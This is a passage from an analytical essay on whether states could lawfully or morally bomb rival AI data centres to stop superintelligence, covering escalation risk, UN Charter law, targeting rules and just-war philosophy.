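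Much of the harm could fall on countries that had no part in these decisions. A war over AI that began elsewhere might reach Taiwan because of its chip factories. China might blockade the island to cut off America's supply of chips, and either side might rather see the factories destroyed than in the other's hands. The researcher who modelled the delay thinks a blockade could backfire if it frightened the US government into giving its best laboratory more computing power than it would otherwise have had. Taiwan's people would suffer first, and the shortage of chips would affect makers of cars, phones and medical equipment everywhere.

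Nobody can calculate the risk of nuclear war reliably, but an invented example shows how repeated attacks add to it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the victim retaliates militarily, a 40% chance that this leads to attacks on major forces or cities, and a 10% chance that the larger war becomes nuclear. The risk of nuclear war from a single strike is then about 3% (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1). If the rival keeps recovering and the attacker has to strike four times, the total risk is about 12%. The real risk would probably rise with each attack, since the victim would be angrier and better prepared. Under the delay model, one strike would probably not be enough, and the need for more strikes would increase the risk of escalation.

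### Could escalation be contained?

There is a reasonable case that a strike would not lead to nuclear war. Both sides would know that a nuclear war would destroy far more than a few data centres, so each would have a strong reason to stop escalating. The attacker could avoid cities and military bases, explain its aims at once, and offer to limit its own AI programme if the rival did the same. The rival could retaliate just enough to satisfy its public.

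States have sometimes behaved like this. After Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor in 2007, it said nothing in public, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor. Syria's president therefore had no public humiliation to avenge, and he didn't retaliate. In June 2025, Iran responded to the American bombing by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, but it gave warning beforehand. The missiles killed nobody, and a ceasefire followed within a day or so.

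Nuclear powers have also fought each other without using nuclear weapons. China and the Soviet Union fought along their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan attacked each other's territory, including air bases, for four days in May 2025. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but it has repeatedly struck targets deep inside Russia, including the Yandex data centres in October 2026. Russia has threatened nuclear retaliation but has not carried it out. So an attack on a nuclear power's data centres does not automatically lead to nuclear war.

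These cases differ from a strike on AI in ways that make them weaker evidence. Israel could keep quiet about bombing one building in the desert, but attacks on dozens of sites in China or the United States would be impossible to hide, because millions of people would lose their banking and email. Russia was already at war when Ukraine hit its data centres, and losing them did not threaten its survival. India and Pakistan could each claim success and stop fighting. An attacker trying to prevent superintelligence would be asking its rival to give up, perhaps permanently, a technology that both think will decide who has power over whom.

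The ceasefire with Iran also lasted only about eight months. The first round of fighting stayed limited but did not settle the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, and the second round killed the country's leader and spread across the Gulf. If an AI programme recovered from a strike in a year or two, the attacker would have to decide again whether to strike, against a rival that had spent the time preparing.

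Escalation would be easiest to contain if every state knew the rules in advance. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage distinguishes a pre-emptive strike from a threat of force by a group of countries against a state that has broken agreed safety standards. The group could begin by restricting trade or cutting off access to chips, and the state would know what it had to do to end the pressure. It would also be less likely to mistake a strike for the start of a conquest. But the standards don't exist yet, and a superpower that rejected them would still have its nuclear weapons.

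Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and so never attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* raises the opposite possibility, that a government might accept the risk of nuclear war if it thought its country's survival was at stake. The two views differ mainly over how sure leaders would be that domination was coming. A government sure enough to begin bombing might also be unwilling to stop if the first attack failed.

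## Would a strike be lawful?

Allies may refuse to help with an attack they consider illegal. Brian Finucane, who used to help draft the American government's legal letters to the UN, writes in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) that Spain and, at first, Britain restricted military cooperation with the United States for this reason when it attacked Iran in February 2026. Japan might also refuse if an American president wanted to bomb Chinese data centres from bases there.

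### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which nearly every state has joined, prohibits members from threatening or using force against another state's territory or political independence. Law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list three exceptions in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*: the other state's consent, authorisation by the UN Security Council, and self-defence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" and requires a state that relies on this right to report to the Council immediately. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) stresses that the state using force bears the entire burden of justifying it.

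Self-defence must also be necessary, which means peaceful alternatives have failed or are unlikely to work. And it must be proportionate, which here means using no more force than it takes to stop the attack.

The UN Charter's ban on force also covers threats. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that a threat of force is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A government that threatened to bomb any rival close to superintelligence might therefore break the Charter even if it never attacked. This is a problem for MAIM, because deterrence works only if rivals know about the threat.

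MAIM's less overt methods are easier to defend legally. Corn and Jensen think that if the United States corrupted China's AI training data, this would probably not count as a use of force. It might still be unlawful interference if it coerced China over matters that are China's to decide, but they believe a carefully designed operation could avoid that. A cyberattack that destroyed a data centre's cooling system and burned out its chips would be harder to distinguish from a bombing. Many lawyers think that Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, was a use of force, although no state has officially taken that position.

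### The *Caroline* test

The usual test for using force before an attack comes from an 1837 border incident between the United States and British Canada. Canadian rebels were using an American ship, the *Caroline*, to carry ammunition. Opinio Juris' *The Other Carolines* (2020) recounts that British forces raided the ship, burned it, killed two men and sent the wreckage over Niagara Falls. In 1841 Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He repeated this to the British envoy Lord Ashburton in 1842. According to Lawfare, the two governments agreed on the law but never on whether the facts justified the raid.

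Taken literally, Webster's words would rule out almost any operation that a government had time to plan, including an attack on dozens of data centres. Most modern lawyers read them as allowing a strike only when an attack is imminent and there is no peaceful way to stop it.

They disagree over whether the test survived the Charter. Some think it did because Article 51 preserves an "inherent" right of self-defence, which they take to include the older right to act against an imminent attack. Others think the article's words "if an armed attack occurs" rule this out. The Chatham House principles (Wilmshurst, 2005), a statement of the law that draws on the views of several British experts, describe the right to act against an imminent attack as "widely, though not universally, accepted".

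### How early is too early?

Governments that accept this right have also disagreed about what "imminent" means. *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us*, a chapter of President George W. Bush's 2002 National Security Strategy, said that lawyers had usually looked for armies, navies and air forces visibly preparing to attack, but that terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction might give no such warning. Bush's government therefore wanted to adapt the idea of imminence and to act against a grave enough threat "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of the attack.

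In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a more careful version. Nicholas Tsagourias, a law professor at the University of Sheffield, quotes it in the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025). Under it, a government should consider how immediate and probable the attack is, whether it is part of a continuing pattern of armed activity, how much harm it would do, and whether there will be a later chance to stop it with less harm to others. The government need not know exactly where the attack will come, but it needs a reasonable and objective basis for thinking that one is imminent. Tsagourias says that Britain, Australia and the United States have adopted this approach.

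Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, defends a related test in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). Under this test, a state may strike first if its enemy has irrevocably decided to attack, is able to do so, and will soon be impossible to stop. If any of these conditions is missing, Schmitt calls the strike preventive and says it has no legal basis unless the Security Council authorises it.

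The table applies these readings to three stages of a rival's AI programme. It assumes that peaceful alternatives have failed.

| When a state may use force | Rival is training a powerful model and has threatened nobody | Rival has vowed to attack and is weeks from finishing | Rival has finished and is about to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once an armed attack has begun | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful until the attack begins |
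| When an attack is about to begin | Unlawful | Probably unlawful | Lawful |
| At the last chance to stop an attack | Almost certainly unlawful | Arguable | Lawful |

The disagreement among lawyers therefore hardly matters when a rival is training a model and has threatened nobody. An intelligence explosion might leave no later chance to act, but Schmitt's test also requires that the rival has decided to attack. Bethlehem's considerations are more flexible, so a lawyer might argue that the scale of the danger makes up for a low probability, but would still have to identify an armed attack that the strike was meant to stop. There might never be such an attack if the rival only wanted to become rich and powerful enough to dictate terms to everyone else.

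Corn and Jensen considered almost this case in 2024. They concluded that China's development of AI was "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States, so the United States could not respond in self-defence.

A state has no right of self-defence against the risk that a rival will lose control of its AI, because an accident is not an armed attack. Lawyers recognise a separate plea of necessity, under which a state may break some obligations to escape a grave and imminent danger. But this plea can't excuse breaking the most basic rules of international law, which most lawyers think include the ban on aggression.

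### Osirak

In 1981, Israel raided Iraq's Osirak reactor, a technology that might one day have become dangerous, and defended the strike as self-defence. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid in *Resolution 487* as a "clear violation" of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. The United States voted in favour, arguing that there was no evidence of an Iraqi attack or plans for one, and that a country's ability to injure or even destroy another is not enough to justify force against it.

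The American argument applies directly to a half-trained AI model, which is at most a possible source of such an ability. The Council also recognised every state's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and China could claim a similar right to develop AI.

The AI case is a little less clear than Iraq's because AI laboratories have no inspectors comparable to those who visited Iraq. Iraq had accepted international inspections of all its nuclear activities, and the inspectors had reported that these were working satisfactorily. A rival developing AI couldn't point to such a report, but it wouldn't have broken a promise to admit inspectors either.

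### The attacks on Iran

Israel had a much stronger case for self-defence against Iran in June 2025 than a state would have against a rival that was only training an AI model. Iranian leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades, and armed groups backed by Iran had been attacking Israel. The day before Israel struck, the International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors. Schmitt added that Israel might not have had another chance, since Iran could have hidden a finished weapon underground.

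On the other hand, American intelligence had judged in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and Iran and the United States were due to hold more talks two days after the attack. Schmitt concluded that Israel's attack failed the traditional test of imminence, but that one could reasonably argue either way under the last-chance test. Tsagourias thought the attack was lawful. Marko Milanovic, another legal scholar, called it "almost certainly illegal", as Middle East Eye reported, and said most international lawyers reject force meant to prevent a future attack.

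The United States and Israel had a weaker legal case when they attacked Iran again in February 2026. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) describes a broad consensus among international lawyers that this attack was unlawful. Shortly before the attack, even Schmitt and two colleagues saw no justification like the one that might have existed in 2025.

The US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) describes the war with Iran as the latest round of a conflict already under way. Finucane replied in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum* (2026) that the statement identified no Iranian attack on Israel or the United States since June 2025, and did not claim that one was imminent. Even if the American argument is sound, it would not justify a strike on China, because the United States and China are not already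 at war.

Many governments were more forgiving than the lawyers. Canada and Australia supported the attack within hours, and Germany's chancellor said that classifying it under international law would have "relatively little effect". Spain called it illegal, and China and Russia condemned it. The Just Security article attributes some of this leniency to Iran's reputation after its government killed thousands of protesters in January. A country that bombed China could not count on the same response, because many countries depend on trade with China.

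The same article warns that governments may revive an older doctrine under which a state could do whatever it thought necessary to survive. The doctrine would suit a government that believed a rival's superintelligence threatened its existence, but China could use it just as easily to justify bombing data centres in Indiana.

An unlawful strike would also give the victim a legal right to fight back. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) argues that Iran's first attacks on Israeli military sites and American forces in 2026 began as lawful self-defence, and that nobody has a right of self-defence against lawful self-defence. If the United States bombed Chinese data centres, China could therefore claim a right to attack the bases the aircraft had flown from, provided its response was necessary and proportionate.

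### Security Council authority and treaties

The Security Council can authorise force without waiting for an armed attack. Under Article 42 of the UN Charter, it may use military action to maintain or restore peace if it considers measures such as sanctions would not be enough. If the Council decided that an AI programme threatened international peace, a strike it authorised would be lawful even if the state running the programme had no plan to attack anyone.

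But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a Security Council decision to authorise a strike. The Council might authorise one on a smaller country that was building superintelligence, but it could not authorise one on American or Chinese data centres without the consent of the country concerned.

The Security Council would also have to word its authorisation carefully. As Finucane points out, the United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq by claiming that Iraq had broken the terms of a 12-year-old ceasefire resolution, rather than by claiming a right to prevent future threats. An authorisation for strikes on AI programmes would be harder to use beyond its original purpose if it named the targets and expired on a fixed date.

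A treaty that banned superintelligence would make it illegal for members to build it, but breaking the treaty would not be an armed attack. The other members could impose sanctions or take the matter to the UN Security Council, but the breach alone would not give them the right to bomb the offender.

Agreeing to inspections doesn't change this, because a country that lets inspectors into a building has not agreed to let anyone destroy it. When the International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in 2025, the agency's rules required the board to refer the matter to the UN but gave no member a right to attack. The UN Security Council also said in Resolution 487 that the bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor threatened the entire inspection system. A government would have less reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres if their reports might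 be used to choose targets.

Consent to an attack would therefore need its own clause, like the enforcement clauses in MIRI's draft treaty. There is some precedent for this, since members of the African Union have agreed that it may intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But lawyers disagree about whether a state that consents to force years in advance is still bound if it objects at the time of the attack. Obligations under the UN Charter also override conflicting obligations under other treaties. A treaty's members can't consent on behalf of a country that never joined.

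### When is a data centre a lawful target?

A separate body of law governs how states fight, whether or not they were entitled to use force. It would apply from the first strike, so even an attack authorised by the Security Council could be a war crime if the attacker chose its targets unlawfully.

An attacker may aim only at military objectives. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a data centre becomes one if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would give the attacker a definite military advantage. A centre that processes intelligence or runs software for choosing targets would usually qualify. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute, told The Intercept (2026) that whether a centre qualifies depends on "the specific facility, at the specific moment".

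A data centre that is training a general-purpose model fits this definition poorly. Until the model works, it contributes nothing to military action. The attacker would need good evidence that the armed forces were going to use the centre, not just a suspicion that they might find the model useful one day. It also isn't enough that the centre trained a military model in the past. If engineers had already copied the finished model to another site, the centre might no longer be a lawful target.

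The prevailing view is that an attacker who is unsure whether a building is civilian must treat it as civilian. Iranian media reported that Iran hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf to identify their role in supporting enemy forces. That would not be a lawful reason, because an attacker must establish a building's role before striking it.

Many data centres serve hospitals and shops as well as armed forces. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) points out that the law treats each one as either a military objective or civilian, with no category in between. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, thinks data centres should never be lawful targets. It cites reports that American and Israeli forces hit at least two in Tehran, including one with reported links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

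If part of a building serves the military, the whole building can become a target. The attacker must still ask whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Israel don't count damage to civilian servers inside such a building, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks attackers must. All three would count foreseeable deaths if a hospital lost its medical systems, but not the inconvenience of being unable to use a banking app.

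### The engineers

AI engineers are normally civilians, and working in a building that is a lawful target doesn't make them lawful targets. An attacker would have to count their likely deaths when judging whether the civilian harm would be excessive, and take feasible steps to reduce those deaths, perhaps by striking when few people were at work.

Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and lawyers disagree about whether research can count. ICRC guidance treats scientists' work as indirect participation. Tsagourias argues that Israel could lawfully target nuclear scientists who were developing weapons for use in a particular conflict, because their expertise was hard to replace. A government might make the same argument about a few leading AI researchers, but it depends on a link to a particular conflict, which would be very hard to show for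 someone improving a commercial chatbot.

Engineers who keep military AI running during a war are in a less certain legal position. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), predicts that armed forces will rely increasingly on such people, and some may have to work near the front line. Governments also have a duty to protect civilians, as far as feasible, from attacks on nearby military sites. They could run military AI in separate buildings, which would give an enemy less reason to bomb the ones where civilian engineers work.

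## Is it morally permissible to attack before a threat is imminent?

A government could accept that bombing a rival's AI programme was illegal and still believe it was morally right. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether a state may attack before a threat is imminent. Many think it is almost never permissible, but for different reasons, some of which apply to AI much better than others. They were writing about armies, reactors and terrorists, so their arguments have to be extended somewhat to cover data centres.

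### Walzer's test

Most people think self-defence can begin before the first blow. In his influential 1977 book *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer compares a threatened state to a person hunted by an enemy who has announced that he means to kill or injure them. Walzer thinks the hunted person is allowed to make a surprise attack on the hunter. States have no police to call, so he thinks they may have to fight sooner than a person in a settled society would.

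Walzer considers Daniel Webster's requirement that the need for self-defence be "instant" and "overwhelming" too strict. Walzer argues that a state may strike once it faces a "sufficient threat", meaning that the enemy clearly intends to do harm, its preparations make that intention dangerous, and waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, would greatly increase the risk.

Walzer thinks Israel faced such a threat in June 1967, even though Egypt probably did not mean to start a war. Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and President Nasser had announced that if war came, the goal would be Israel's destruction. Egypt could keep its regular soldiers on the border indefinitely, while Israel relied on reservists who could not stay in uniform for long. Waiting would have left Israel open to attack at any time. Kurtulus's doubts about whether the war was strictly pre-emptive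 therefore do little to weaken Walzer's defence of it.

Intent to injure would be the hardest part of this test to establish for an AI programme, because a government may want the best AI in the world for wealth, prestige or safety from its enemies. Walzer discounts leaders' boasts, so a slogan about winning the AI race would not count as evidence of intent, but a document ordering the armed forces to use the finished system to disable another country's nuclear weapons would.

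Active preparation is harder to judge. Walzer says the military build-up of an ordinary arms race is not a threat unless it breaks a limit the states have agreed, formally or tacitly. A large training run looks like part of an arms race today, but it would look more like a threat if both countries had promised not to attempt it. An agreement on AI could therefore affect whether a strike is morally permissible, even if breaking it gave nobody a legal right to attack.

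The risk of waiting is the strongest part of the case, because an intelligence explosion might leave no later chance to act. But Walzer requires all three elements together, so by his standard this risk alone does not justify striking a rival that has shown no intention of attacking.

Walzer was arguing partly against Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century jurist who thought that a neighbour's growing power could justify war if the neighbour had also shown ambition and refused to give guarantees. Vattel's reasoning is close to the commitment problem. Walzer would accept that a declining state might have a rational motive for war, but not that it had a right to start one.

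### Luban's exception for rogue states

The legal philosopher David Luban reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Preventive War* (2004), he asks what would happen if states generally followed a rule that let them attack whenever fighting now would be better than fighting later. Many more wars would become permissible, and leaders would be deciding on them in situations where honest people disagree about the evidence and frightened people judge it badly. The rule would also turn rivals into threats to each other, because each would know that the other might attack at any moment based on a private estimate of risk.

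In *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, Shue (2005) argues that permitting states to strike before a threat is imminent would give them more reason to do so. While most states refrain from striking first, each can usually wait safely, which makes it safer for the others to wait too. Once striking first becomes acceptable, each state has to worry that its rival will do so out of fear, and both can end up attacking in self-defence. Shue makes an exception for terrorists who are determined to kill whatever anyone else does, since no change of policy could make them more dangerous. That exception does not apply to the United States and China, as each watches the other's AI policy closely and adjusts its own.

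Luban also makes an exception for what he calls rogue states. These are militaristic, have an ideology that approves of violence and a record of acting on it, and are building up the means to threaten others. His model is Hitler's Germany in the mid-1930s. Luban thinks the imminence of an attack by such a state should be judged by its probability, so a potential victim may strike first if an attack is very likely, even if it is not due soon.

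Luban argues against adding up that probability over many years. Suppose the threshold for calling an attack imminent is 80%, and a rival has a 10% chance of attacking in any given year. The chance that it attacks within *N* years is 1 − 0.9^*N*, which passes 80% after a little more than 15 years. A government could therefore call almost any rival an imminent threat by looking far enough ahead. But Luban argues that a 10% yearly risk suggests the rival probably has no intention of attacking. The argument for a strike has to rest on the rival's history, policies and present aims, and the possibility that a future leader will become hostile is not enough.

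That rules out a common argument for striking AI programmes, which is that nobody can know what a country will do with superintelligence. Luban's other limits make the exception even narrower.

Luban thought only the potential victim may strike. In his view, an Iraqi nuclear programme might have justified an attack by Iran or Israel, but not by the United States, which Iraq was much less likely to attack. This limit would exclude hardly any states in the case of AI, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage could threaten every other country, so nearly all of them could claim to be potential victims.

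Luban also requires the threat to be an armed attack on people's basic rights, not a loss of prosperity. Otherwise, he says, Japan could have justified its attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, since it feared that the American navy would cut off the imports its economy needed. Much of what governments fear about falling behind in AI is economic. A country that would be poorer and less influential in a world run on Chinese or American AI has a reason to compete, but on Luban's account those losses would not justify bombing its rival.

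North Korea would fit Luban's description of a rogue state quite well, but it has little hope of getting superintelligence except by stealing it. The case for calling China a rogue state is much weaker. China invaded Vietnam in 1979 and threatens to take Taiwan by force, but its recent record of war is shorter than that of the United States, the country most likely to bomb it. Byrne (2011), reviewing *Preemption*, a collection of essays on preventive war, notes that Luban later suggested the United States "can reasonably be suspected of veering toward rogue status". If the two leading AI powers can each make a respectable case that the other is a rogue state, the exception starts to look like the general licence for preventive war that Luban wanted to avoid.

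### Who would the strike kill?

The people in a dangerous government's data centres may not be dangerous themselves. Philosophers say that someone is liable to attack if they have lost their right not to be attacked through their own actions. McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, argues that the deepest problem with preventive war is that it tends to kill people who are not liable.

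McMahan imagines a five-year-old with a rare set of genes that makes it more than 99% likely that he will become a serial killer, whatever treatment he receives. Society might be justified in locking him up for life, but this would wrong him because he has done nothing yet, and society would owe him as normal and happy a life as it could arrange. The high probability gives people a reason to protect themselves from him, but it doesn't make him liable to being locked up.

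In a second case, you have an illness that will paralyse you completely in about a week. An old enemy has told you he will kill you then, and you have read the detailed plan in his diary. The police think you are deluded and you have nowhere else to go. McMahan thinks you may kill him now because, unlike the boy, he has made himself liable by planning a murder. On this view, imminence matters mainly as evidence, because an attack that is about to happen is usually, but not always, more certain than one planned for next year.

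The second case closely resembles what some people fear from superintelligence, which is that one country will become helpless while its enemy gets ready. But governments usually lack evidence like the diary. A government that sees only a rival's growing data centres knows that it may soon be weak, but not that anyone plans to take advantage.

McMahan allows that an earlier offence can also create liability, if it contributes to the later danger and is evidence of it. If Iraq had kept chemical or nuclear weapons in 2003 in defiance of the ceasefire it had accepted, that might have created liability. Secretly training a model that a treaty prohibited might be a similar offence. Persecuting dissidents, however wicked, would not create liability unless it made an attack on other countries more likely.

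McMahan thinks there is a very strong case that Israel's bombing of Osirak was legitimate. Iraq was officially still at war with Israel, and a state newspaper had said the reactor was meant for use against the "Zionist enemy". McMahan also gives weight to the raid's timing, on a Sunday when the French engineers were away, and says that nobody was hurt. In fact, the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. So even the most clear-cut example of a preventive strike involved killing people whose liability is open to question, though this doesn't settle whether the raid was right.

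### Four people at a data centre

Suppose that a government secretly plans to use an AI system to attack and subjugate other countries, that the system will work, and that bombing the data centre is the only way to stop it. These assumptions make the case for a strike about as strong as it could be. Even then, the people the bombs might kill would differ greatly in what they had done.

In *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, McMahan considers whether soldiers in their barracks can be liable to attack, though they may know nothing of their leaders' plans for an unjust war. McMahan argues that they can be if they chose to join the army, if they would obey an order to fight, and if their government will in fact give that order. They may be blameless, but anyone who joins an army can foresee that it might fight an unjust war, and McMahan thinks it is fairer for them to bear the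 consequences of that choice than for their victims to do so.

**A researcher who knows the risk** comes closest to meeting these conditions. She suspects what the government wants the system for and could find other work, but stays because the problem is interesting and the pay is good. Her work makes the attack possible. It would be harder to call her liable if she had joined to make the system safer or was secretly trying to slow the project, since she might then be reducing the danger.

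**A technician who does not know about the attack** repairs the cooling system in what his employer describes as a commercial cloud centre. His work contributes to the attack too, but ignorance is a better defence for him than for a soldier, because soldiers know that they may have to kill people, while he has no particular reason to expect that his repairs will help a military conquest. He would have less of an excuse if the company were well known for its military work. Even then, his share of the responsibility would be tiny, and McMahan holds that a person's liability shrinks with their responsibility.

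**A guard** looks more like a combatant than the technician does, especially if he is a soldier. He might well be liable if commandos had to get past him to reach the chips, but a missile doesn't have to. Liability, as McMahan defines it, depends on the harm being necessary to prevent the threat, or an unavoidable side effect of preventing it, so the guard's uniform alone could not justify aiming at him. He may also reasonably believe that he is protecting his colleagues from terrorists.

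**A nearby resident** has done nothing that could make her liable, even if she pays taxes to the government and buys her electricity from the same power station. If a missile misses and kills her, the attacker's only defence is that her death was an unintended side effect of preventing something much worse. This may sometimes justify the attack, but the attacker still wrongs her, and McMahan thinks it would owe compensation.

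The people most responsible for the danger are the least likely to be in a data centre when it is attacked. Researchers usually work in offices, often in another city, and the political leaders who made the plan are even further away. A night-time raid would mostly kill technicians and guards. McMahan notices the same pattern in ordinary preventive wars, which kill soldiers rather than the leaders who did the planning.

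A strike on a data centre is aimed at chips, and the attacker could warn the staff to leave. This is an advantage over bombing a barracks, where the purpose is to kill soldiers. But the researchers' knowledge would survive, so an attacker that wanted a long delay would be tempted to kill them deliberately. If the rival retaliated, most of the dead on both sides would be people with no connection to AI.

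### Danger without hostile intent

Unlike the government in that example, most AI developers have no plan to attack, and many say they are trying to help everyone. Someone who fears loss of control might reply that good intentions don't matter much, because people who knowingly build something that could kill millions of others have made themselves liable by taking the risk.

McMahan provides some support for this. He imagines a careful driver with a well-maintained car who sets off for the cinema. Through a freak accident, the car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian, who can save himself only by killing her. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill her. Although she was neither hostile nor careless, he thinks she is liable to be killed because she chose to do something that she knew carried a small risk of killing an innocent person. If she is liable, the case for liability seems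 much stronger for someone who builds a system they believe has a 10% chance of destroying civilisation.

This reply has several problems. McMahan admits that not everyone agrees about the driver, and people who think she keeps her right to life are unlikely to be persuaded by a comparison with her. The pedestrian also acts when the car is already coming towards him, whereas bombing an unfinished AI system is more like shooting the driver in her garage because her car might go out of control later. McMahan's soldiers, too, are liable only if they would go on to fight. If a system has a 20% chance of escaping, four out of five such strikes would kill engineers whose work was never going to hurt anyone.

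McMahan says that someone who is seriously considering a murder can be liable even if there is only a 10% chance that they will go through with it. But that person is to blame for wanting to kill, unlike an AI engineer who hopes to cure cancer. It is much less obvious that a 10% risk is enough for liability when nobody means any harm.

The reply may also justify attacking too many people. Virologists who study dangerous diseases impose a small risk of catastrophe on everyone, as do people who maintain nuclear weapons. Luban points out that if the source of a harm made no difference, a state that knowingly released large amounts of greenhouse gas would become a legitimate target. He would therefore exclude threats that don't come from what the target intends to do. Superintelligence may be far more dangerous than any of these, but a defender of strikes who relies on that difference is arguing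 mainly from how many people would die if nobody stopped the engineers, and no longer from what the engineers have done.

The driver's case does show that meaning no harm is not a complete defence. If a laboratory's staff warned that the system was unsafe and its managers cut the testing to finish first, the laboratory would be responsible for the danger in a way that a careful one would not. A rival government would have great difficulty telling the two apart from abroad.

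### Rodin's case against preventive war

The Oxford philosopher David Rodin takes an even stricter view than Walzer. He rejects preventive war altogether and, as Cook (2010) explains in another review of *Preemption*, thinks that pre-emptive attacks also violate people's rights. He therefore wouldn't accept a strike even on a rival that was about to use its finished system.

Byrne describes two of Rodin's arguments. One is that nobody can work out "the long-term balance of consequences" of a war, so nobody can justify starting one by claiming that it will do more good than harm. A critic could object that nobody can show that holding back will turn out better either. But someone who proposes to kill people usually has to give a reason, and uncertainty about the consequences is a weak reason.

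Rodin also argues against Luban's comparison of dangerous states to criminal conspirators, whom the police may arrest before they commit the crime. Rodin answers that modern states have standing armies, and that their planners are always preparing for war, including for attacks. If preparation were enough to make a state a conspirator, almost every state would be one. A state planning a preventive strike would be among the clearest examples, and its intended victim could claim a right to strike it first.

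This argument is especially strong for AI, because every major power is putting AI into its armed forces and military AI is hard to tell from civilian AI. Analysts in rival states who look for signs of military preparation in each other's AI programmes will certainly find some. Under MAIM, states would also prepare to sabotage one another's projects, which would give each state another hostile plan to discover.

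McMahan's example of the paralysed patient is the best answer to Rodin. McMahan (2004), *War as Self-Defense*, a response to Rodin's book on the subject, agrees that one may not normally kill a sleeping person who is likely to be a deadly threat the next day. But it is hard to believe that the patient must wait for a murderer whose diary he has read. Rodin's absolute rule against attacking before a threat is imminent seems too strong as an account of what could ever be right. It looks much better as a rule for governments, which rarely have evidence as strong as the diary and often wrongly think they do.

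According to Byrne, Shue, who edited *Preemption* with Rodin, would permit an early attack only if it were urgent, went no further than removing the danger, rested on "well-verified, solid intelligence", and followed principles that other countries could accept. Shue thinks these conditions are extremely hard to satisfy. A strike on an AI programme might be urgent, but the other conditions would be hard to meet, because the intelligence would be poor and the attacker might need to hit dozens of sites more than once.

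### If the builder endangers its own people

If a government might lose control of the AI it is building, its own people are in danger too, which the older debate about preventive war mostly doesn't consider. The government is a bit like a man who stores explosives in the block of flats where he lives. He has nothing against his neighbours, but they can reasonably demand that he stop.

A country's citizens could perhaps agree to risk their own lives in this way, in return for the wealth and medicine that AI might bring. But they have no right to accept the risk on behalf of foreigners, who would share the danger whether or not they shared the benefits. This gives other countries a serious complaint, even if they can't show that the builder is aggressive. Yet Walzer's test and Luban's exception both give less support to a strike against an accident than to one against an attack.

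A strike is hard to justify as a rescue of the people in the country it hits, because nobody would have asked for their consent. McMahan says that consent to being killed has to be free and informed. The resident near the data centre might, on reflection, be glad to face a small risk from a missile to escape a larger risk from the system. But guessing what she would have agreed to is a poor substitute for her consent, especially when the government bombing her makes the guess. She would also have to consider the war that might follow.

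The neighbours' complaint about the explosives gives them good reason to call the police, evacuate the building or break in and remove the detonators. It does not by itself show that they may blow up his flat while his children are at home. Whether a large enough danger could justify doing so, and who would be entitled to decide, are questions about stakes more than about liability.

### If the attacker is building the same thing

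The governments best able to destroy a rival's AI programme have large programmes of their own. Critics would call such a strike hypocritical, with some justification, but hypocrisy alone may not make it impermissible.

McMahan argues that supporters of a principle permitting preventive war must be able to accept it when others apply it to them. The Bush administration justified invading Iraq partly by saying that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, had recently fought aggressive wars and had threatened the United States. Critics replied that much the same was true of the United States, and nobody in Washington thought this gave Iraq a right to attack. A principle that allowed states to bomb any project that could lead to superintelligence would also permit attacks on American projects.

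An American official might object that the comparison is unfair because American superintelligence would be in good hands. McMahan agrees that only an unjust threat can justify a preventive attack, but observes that most people in most countries believe their own threats are just. The objection is also irrelevant if the danger is loss of control, because a system that escapes is no safer for having been built in a democracy.

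However, an attacker's hypocrisy doesn't make the rival's project harmless. Suppose two men in the same street are both building bombs in their kitchens. If one of them breaks in and wrecks the other's bomb, the neighbours are safer. The neighbours still have a right to be free of the danger, even if the person acting on that right is a hypocrite.

Having his own bomb does weaken his claim that he had to use force. Killing must be a last resort, and a state that could remove part of the danger by closing its own programme has not reached that point. The state may also have helped to create the threat. McMahan considers a similar case in a footnote, in which someone pretends to be about to attack and the victim believes it and starts to fight back. He argues that the bluffer may not then hurt the victim in self-defence, because the bluffer is mainly responsible for the fact that somebody will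 get hurt. A government whose race for superintelligence had frightened its rival into racing would be in a similar position, though the rival would share the blame for joining in.

If a rival's researchers are liable to attack because they are building something that could kill everyone, then so are any of the attacker's own researchers who are doing the same work with the same doubts. A US president who accepted this argument would have to admit that China could make it about engineers in California.

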